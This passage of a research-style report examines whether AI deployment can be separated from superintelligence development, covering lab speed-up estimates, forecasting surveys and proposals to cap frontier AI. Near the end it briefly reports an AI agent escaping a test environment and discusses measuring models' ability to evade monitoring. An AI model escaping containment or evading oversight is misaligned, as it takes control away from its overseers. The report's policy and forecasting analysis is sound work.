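Redwood Research doubts that the gain was fourfold, but also thinks Anthropic's figure of about forty is much too high. In the assessment it published with its Mythos model, Anthropic put the overall speed-up at "well short of" a factor of two. METR's note suggested that the speed-up could reach two within about a year. The same report from a laboratory can therefore suggest either a modest improvement or the start of something much faster, though the comparison is rough because the estimates use slightly different measures of productivity.

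Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

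Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both accounts could be true. AI may do a large share of the research and still only keep progress at its usual pace if the remaining problems are getting harder, which the self-improvement equation allows for through β. Google also released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, so some of the gains may have come after the October report. For the period it covers, the report is better evidence than the interview because it gives figures.

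### What the companies gain from their own figures

Anthropic's financial figures are fairly trustworthy because investors can sue a company that misstates its revenue in a share offering. Nobody can check Anthropic's estimates of research speed in the same way. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

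The companies also have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor might pay more for a company that seems close to achieving this. But when Anthropic assesses whether a new model is dangerous, a low estimate of the speed-up makes the model easier to release. Google similarly has an interest in telling regulators that AI isn't accelerating its research and telling customers that its models are improving quickly. These incentives don't show that either company's figures are wrong, but they are a reason to consider which audience each claim was for.

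Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers report how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is used. In one week of July, AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

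The 12% is a share of computing, so it isn't directly comparable with the warning level Sarma and colleagues suggest, which is AI doing half of all AI research work. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Their reports would be much better evidence than Anthropic's own if they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

### Models that most people can't use

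A developer can keep a capability almost to itself by restricting a model or never releasing it. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to anyone but has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it. Most people therefore have the model's general abilities without some of its most dangerous ones. This is a small example of separating deployment from capability by policy, though Anthropic chose the policy itself.

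Google let only selected users try Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model in the world. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release that month, after the model fell short in alignment tests. Anthropic used an internal model to produce the October proof that refuted two long-standing assumptions in computer science about how quickly a computer can solve certain basic problems. Other researchers could check and improve the proof but had no access to the model.

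Advanced capability can exist before people outside the laboratory can use it, so capability and deployment are already separate in time on a small scale. Most of the known gaps are short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. But outsiders learn about a secret model only if the developer mentions it or publishes something it made, so longer gaps could exist without their knowledge.

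For now, a developer that wants superintelligence has good reason to keep selling its models. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing serves customers. If it withdrew Claude and gave all its chips to research, it would have at most about one and a half times as much research computing, while customers' money has helped it buy four times as much computing each year. If AI researchers could make rapid progress without more chips, a developer might gain more from using its best model in-house than from selling it, and the public could be left with an older one.

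## What forecasters expect of capability and of use

The developers know most about what their unreleased models can do, but they stand to gain or lose money from what other people believe. Outside forecasters know less and usually have less at stake. Their forecasts are hard to compare, because computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast its effects. Researchers have recently made comparison easier by asking the same people about both. The strongest AI that most of their questions describe is better than people at most or all tasks, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence.

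### Strong AI, ordinary growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it, and two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists.

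Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, can do the work of every paralegal and customer service agent, and does years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation or social norms could delay use.

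Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for 2030. The economists gave the slow scenario 39% on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

Each person then forecast the American economy twice over. They first took account of everything they believed, including their doubts about AI. They then made conditional forecasts, in which they assumed that a particular scenario had come true. The median economist answered as follows (growth is the yearly average over five years):

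| | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of GDP | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults who have a job or are looking for one | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

The median economist therefore thinks that AI able to outperform people at most tasks would raise growth by less than one percentage point by 2030. The effects would accumulate, making the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than in the overall forecast, and Karger and colleagues attribute a loss of roughly 10 million workers to AI. But the United States grew faster than this for two decades after the Second World War. In the GATE model, by contrast, growth can pass 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks. Even the AI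 experts expected only 5.3% growth in 2050 if progress was rapid.

The forecasts of working hours are the clearest sign that economists distinguish what AI can do from how much people use it. Even when economists assume AI could do most jobs as cheaply as a person, they expect people to use it in less than a quarter of their working hours. The figure leaves out people AI has replaced, since they have no working hours to count, but this can't explain much of why it is so low. Economists expect rapid progress to lower the share of adults in the labour force by only 1.7 percentage points in 2030.

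When economists explained their growth forecasts, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, adds that the economists expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars to hold growth back. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

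The survey is good evidence that economists expect long delays, but it can't show that they are right. If factories were slow to electrify mainly because they were waiting for cheap power, as Fiszbein and colleagues found, then economists who rely on that example may share a mistake that averaging their answers would not remove. Karger and colleagues also suspect that some respondents kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey showed them charts of it.

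### Is the dispute about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts. Two reflect each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and how the economy would respond. The other two reflect disagreement between people on the same two questions.

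About 84% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about whether AI progress will be rapid accounts for 0.3%, and disagreement about how the economy would respond accounts for 16.1%. About 98% of the disagreement between economists is therefore about how the economy would respond.

A rough calculation shows why the last figure is so small. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, this 13-point difference in probability changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. Economists' views on rapid progress therefore explain little of the gap between the quarter who forecast growth of 2% or less and the quarter who forecast 3% or more.

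The result depends on the assumption that even very capable AI has modest effects. Someone who expected rapid progress to bring growth of 25% would raise their overall forecast a lot if they came to see rapid progress as more likely. The survey contained few such people, so Cunningham could still be right about the wider argument between economists and AI developers.

Karger and colleagues also combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so any disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. But median growth is only 0.6 percentage points higher with moderate progress than with slow progress, so moving 43 points of probability from one to the other would change a growth forecast by about a quarter of a point. That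 is more than the effect of views on rapid progress, but much less than the full spread of growth forecasts.

A comparison by Karger and colleagues also suggests that economic forecasts depend only weakly on beliefs about AI. In February 2026, a different panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the surveyed economists had, but the two groups' economic forecasts differed little.

These forecasts are better evidence about whether widespread deployment and superintelligence would arrive at different times than about whether one would help cause the other. Respondents said what would happen to the economy if AI improved rapidly, but not how fast AI would improve if firms stopped buying it. They could have given the same answers whether or not they thought developers need customers' money. To find out which they believe, researchers could ask how likely rapid progress would be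 if people were still using AI in only 5% of their working hours in 2029.

### A panel that answers every month

The other panel was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

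The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth round of forecasts, from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

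These dates are earlier than the full forecast implies, because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s. The definition also includes some deployment, because a system that its developer used only for its own research, and didn't sell, wouldn't count. We therefore can't tell from the forecast whether the panel expects a laboratory to have AGI, or even superintelligence, long before customers do.

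Forecasters in later rounds also expected some abilities to spread slowly. In June and July 2026, experts forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that many forecasters doubted new treatments would matter much in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. Experts also expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in 2050 to 5% in rich countries, from about 2% over the past two decades, and to about 6% in developing countries, from 4.4% in 2025.

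The panel has answered one policy question, which concerns use more than development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the round closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. A ban on release would slow diffusion but might do nothing to stop superintelligence, because the developer could still use the model in its own research.

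Two rounds came closer to asking about causes. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth to find out whether forecasters expect AI-driven research to cause an explosion in AI's abilities, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the eighth, it asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of that round omits the answers. Such questions can reveal more than dates do. For example, a forecaster who thinks a lack of customers could block AGI believes that capability may depend on use, which a forecast of "2050" doesn't show.

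### Which forecasts have held up so far

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower.

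OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof about a year after the survey. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year. Even the experts who said 81% implied only about a 10% chance in the first year. Unlikely things happen, so this one result doesn't prove the forecasters wrong.

But other forecasts of ability erred in the same direction. In the eighth round, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. Before it closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, so a model had almost reached the year-end forecast by 8 May. The median expert also saw an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. If this measure has since doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have generally done, a model would have passed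 eight hours around October 2026.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. The finding suits Todd's 2025 argument that AGI might arrive by 2030, but Todd also judges those 2025 forecasts too cautious.

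The panel's forecasts of use look more accurate. In 2025 the institute asked the panel to forecast the share of American working hours assisted by generative AI, as estimated by a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study or a similar one. The experts' answers were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on the question. A steady rise from 2025 to 2027 would put the share at about 6% in 2026. The measured share was 6.3% in the second quarter and 5.3% in August.

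The forecast for 2030 is much less certain, because nobody yet knows whether the summer fall was real. The share was 4.1% in 2024. If it keeps growing at the pace it did from then until August 2026, it will be roughly 9% in 2030, close to the 10.1% that the economists expect. If the pace is measured only up to the second quarter, the share will be roughly 15%, nearer to LEAP's 18%.

LEAP's experts underestimated AI's capabilities but were roughly right about its use. If use closely followed capability, AI's unexpectedly fast progress should have led to unexpectedly wide use, and so far it hasn't. This supports the view that gains in capability and in use can come at different times, at least over a year or so. However, this is a weak test of the adoption forecast, because a share that changes by a point or two a year is easy to predict a year ahead.

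### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

People often cite an older survey as evidence of a much longer delay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later.

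Sarma and colleagues write that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". On that reading, AI researchers expect society to take 69 years to adopt machines that can already do everything, longer than factories took to adopt electricity.

The wording of the questions doesn't support this. Grace and colleagues defined the first milestone as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They defined an occupation as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone had built those machines. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together.

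Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. Different people answered the two questions. Those who forecast the automation of occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the people who answered about tasks had been told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite being told not to, so a belief in slow diffusion could explain part of the gap, but the survey doesn't measure how much. Elsewhere in their review, Sarma and colleagues count the gap as a framing effect, which is the better reading.

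A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Researchers who were asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of surpassing people at every task put it 17 years away. Those who were asked for the probability in particular years put the 50% point 34 years away. Answers that vary this much with wording are weak evidence about dates.

The survey's detailed forecasts have also held up poorly. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three. They most often named computer and mathematical occupations as likely to be among the last that machines could take over.

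Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and less effort from researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they were right, chips would probably remain the bottleneck and developers would keep needing outside money. But the differences between the inputs were fairly small, and many respondents gave extreme answers, which suggests they misunderstood the question.

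### Individual forecasts from November 2026

Survey medians combine forecasts from people with very different ideas of how AI will develop. Individual forecasters can be clearer about what they expect to happen first. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project's forecasting team, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that by 10 November the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially.

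The forecasters changed their minds largely because of a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new forecast is based on a rather uncertain estimate. One company could reach the milestone internally while the share of working hours assisted by AI stayed near 5%.

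Ege Erdil's November forecast gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In an explosion that early, AI research would speed up so much that extraordinary ability would arrive within about two years, before most workplaces could have changed. If automation instead takes more than a decade, AI would have time to spread through the economy as it improves.

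The two numbers also imply how Erdil's forecast should change if the explosion doesn't come. Suppose that an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation by 2040. Then 20 of the 50 percentage points that Erdil gives to full automation by 2040 come from the explosion, and the other 30 come from the slower route. If 2028 ends without an explosion, the chance of full automation by 2040 falls to 30 out of 80, or about 38%. Unless something else had changed by then, Erdil would have to move the median past 2040.

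## Laws and plans that allow AI use but restrict superintelligence

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that developers don't deliberately slow down. Several groups have proposed ways to make them slow down while leaving everyone else free to use AI. Each proposal needs a limit on which AI is permitted, and someone able to enforce it. A limit set too low would ban chatbots that people already use, and one set too high might not take effect in time to stop a superintelligence.

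Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. That October, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he runs, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel to its *AI 2027*, and called the recommendations in it Plan A. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that September. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits for developers in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

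| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Statement on Superintelligence*** | Building superintelligence, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified | AI tools |
| ***Keep the Future Human*** | Models that need more than a fixed amount of computing, and systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent | Regulators and courts, with help from chip makers | Systems within the caps that lack at least one of the three traits |
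| **Plan A** | Rapid AI-driven research, and any model above a ceiling that rises over time | American and Chinese inspectors, who check each other's data centres | Any model below the ceiling |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks and, for a time, all advanced development | A new federal agency and the criminal courts | Less capable AI |
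| **OpenAI's proposal** | AI that exceeds people by more than an agreed margin | Not specified | Anything below the current limit, which might include some superintelligence |

### What the public says it wants

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence long, with a short preface that welcomes AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and of political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement has no test for when a system counts as superintelligence, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign. Without a test, though, a company could also endorse the statement and keep calling each new model a tool.

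A comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites an American poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. People who want a permanent ban and people who expect proof of safety next year can both agree with "until it is safe". Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing these answers, so a poll that asked whether they would accept slower medical progress in return would be more informative.

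Many of the people who want to wait must also use AI. In Harvard University's survey, 60.8% of working-age adults used generative AI. If that figure and the 64% who want to wait applied to the same population, at least 24.8% of it would belong to both groups. In the executive summary of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people want useful tools but not machines that replace them, and concludes, "We can have one without the other."

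### A bar that today's AI may already clear

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit developing or deploying a forbidden system. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The Act would also pause advanced development until a new agency had written safety rules. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have cabinet rank.

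The difficulty is in defining superintelligence. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. They also count any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than the usual one of far exceeding the best humans, and the summary doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. If it means an average adult, the leading chatbots may already qualify.

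The bill would also outlaw systems with listed traits that its sponsors regard as precursors of superintelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That objection is strong, judging by the definition alone. Prosecutors might not bring cases over chatbots, but a company would be unwise to rely on that when its staff could go to prison. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill anyway.

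Sanders had already proposed a simpler restriction in March, in a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed protections against AI's dangers. Officials could enforce this easily, because a large building site is hard to hide. But it might restrict ordinary use more than superintelligence, because a developer short of chips could turn customers away and continue its research. That research might still lead to superintelligence if software can improve quickly on a fixed number of chips, as Eth and Davidson think possible.

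### Counting computation

In Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes two caps on computing, which regulators can count. The first would limit the total computing behind any model's output to 10^27 arithmetic operations. The second would limit a model's running speed to 10^20 operations a second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fiftieth of the first cap.

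The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. For AGI, which might fit under them, Aguirre relies mainly on liability. Everyone responsible for a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had taken reasonable care. Executives could sometimes face criminal charges. A developer that could show its system was weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability instead. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous work, and in time a regulator would license the most capable systems. The criminal charges and court orders matter because damages alone are a weak deterrent when a company can lose only a limited amount.

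Much of the enforcement would rely on features built into AI chips. Many phones have hardware that lets the owner disable them after a theft, and AI chips could have similar features. A chip could report its location, block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a government could require these features without inspecting every office that uses AI.

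A fixed cap soon becomes out of date, however. If the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since GPT-4, they passed 10^27 operations around the start of 2026, so a cap that left room for growth when Aguirre proposed it would now restrict current models. Better software, on the other hand, makes a fixed cap too loose. If it brings a threefold gain each year, as Genewein and colleagues report, a regulator would have to cut the cap to about 4 × 10^24 within five years to hold ability steady. That is below 10^25, the level at which Aguirre would first require companies to report. Aguirre accepts that the caps might have to come down, and that computing might eventually stop being a useful measure.

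*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. People could keep using today's AI applications. Restricting research would make a cap on training last longer, but research is much harder to police than chips because someone can work out a better algorithm on paper. Regulators would also have to decide which questions scientists may study.

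### A slowdown under inspection

Plan A would let AI keep improving, but more slowly. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba can still train and sell models, but only up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at about the level of the greatest human experts and use that AI to work out how to make stronger systems safe.

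The plan treats training and use differently. Centres that train frontier models would have to disclose their research, while centres that serve customers would keep their business private. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that disclosure should mean "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that training produces). The group also wants AI to spread widely and thinks it could transform the economy well before superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects that output could double every year even during the "slowdown".

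The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the 1.5% it had hidden. The second estimate depends heavily on how fast software improves. If software became three times as efficient each year, then after just under four years the hidden chips could do as much useful work as all the country's chips do now. The plan therefore includes measures to slow progress in algorithms. The plan's openness undermines these measures, because a secret project could read about every improvement the inspected companies made.

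Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares American fears about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The American side may be harder to persuade. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, October 2026) reports that the president refused the kind of cooperation the plan depends on. Even a signed deal might not last. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The longer the two countries wait, the more chances the deal has to collapse, which is one reason the plan keeps raising the ceiling instead of freezing it.

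### Limits measured by how well AI predicts text

Developers have begun to propose their own limits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly doubt they can safely slow down alone, which would make sense if each loses business by stopping first. In late September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

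Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than have humans lose control of the future. They say developers should pass each new threshold of ability only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. The model gives a probability to every possible next fragment, and a tester records the probability of the one that actually appeared. Suppose these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three fragments. The perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

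Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what people admire in AI comes from its ability to predict. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that their loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

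Independent evidence suggests that the measure is meaningful. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models of different sizes performed about equally well on other tasks if their losses were the same. But the models they compared had the same training text, design and way of dividing text into fragments, none of which rival developers share.

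Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, and it can become much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures, in which ability is a score on Anthropic's internal index:

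| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.90, they could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was considerably less capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pretraining has since improved quickly, so the measure would be more useful now.

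Kaplan adds that a developer can change its score by altering the mixture of training data or the format of the test. For instance, a company close to the limit could train its model on less code, so that the model predicted the test code badly while improving at everything else. The most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

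Kaplan himself says that Pachocki had suggested basing limits on loss together with other measurements, so the two sides are closer than they appear in the exchange. Enforcement is the larger gap. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The commentator Stephen Downes therefore thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). That is a little harsh, since OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. Mink reports that Pachocki has also asked for mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce (*OpenAI's chief scientist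 calls for an AI slowdown*).

### Is China already making the separation?

China's government has a plan for spreading AI that doesn't depend on superintelligence. The State Council's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. It calls for use of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The targets measure how many people and firms use AI, not how much they use it, so a factory worker with an AI assistant on their phone might count even if the factory itself doesn't use AI.

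The AI Plus plan sets no target for AGI, but leading Chinese companies are pursuing it. Some Western commentators conclude from the plan that China is pursuing diffusion instead, which describes the government's published priorities fairly well but not these companies' aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the eventual aim. Alibaba had already announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. The AI Plus plan also calls for stronger base models and more computing power.

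American export controls also make it hard to tell what China would prefer. A country that can't buy enough advanced chips for the largest training runs has good reason to concentrate on using AI well, whatever it thinks of superintelligence. If more chips became available, Chinese companies might use more of them for frontier training.

The AI Plus plan is therefore good evidence that a government can promote AI use without making superintelligence official policy. But it does little to show that Chinese developers would stay behind if American ones stopped, so an American president who agreed to a slowdown would still want to inspect China's data centres. Chinese leaders would want the same access to American data centres, since OpenAI and Anthropic also sell everyday tools while working on much more powerful systems.

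### Telling use from training

Inspectors would need a way to tell what a data centre was doing. Pretraining a frontier model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions takes only small groups of chips working together. Aguirre's approved lists would limit how many other chips each chip could connect to, so a company could serve millions of customers but would struggle to pretrain a very large model.

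Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a chip runs much the same computation when a model attempts a practice problem as when it answers a customer. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which is the kind of training that is easiest to disguise as ordinary business.

Inspectors could ask for more information, such as a cryptographic record of which program each chip ran. But they would have to show, without reading customers' messages, that a data centre was only serving customers. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the technology Plan A needs for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare, which may be too long if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

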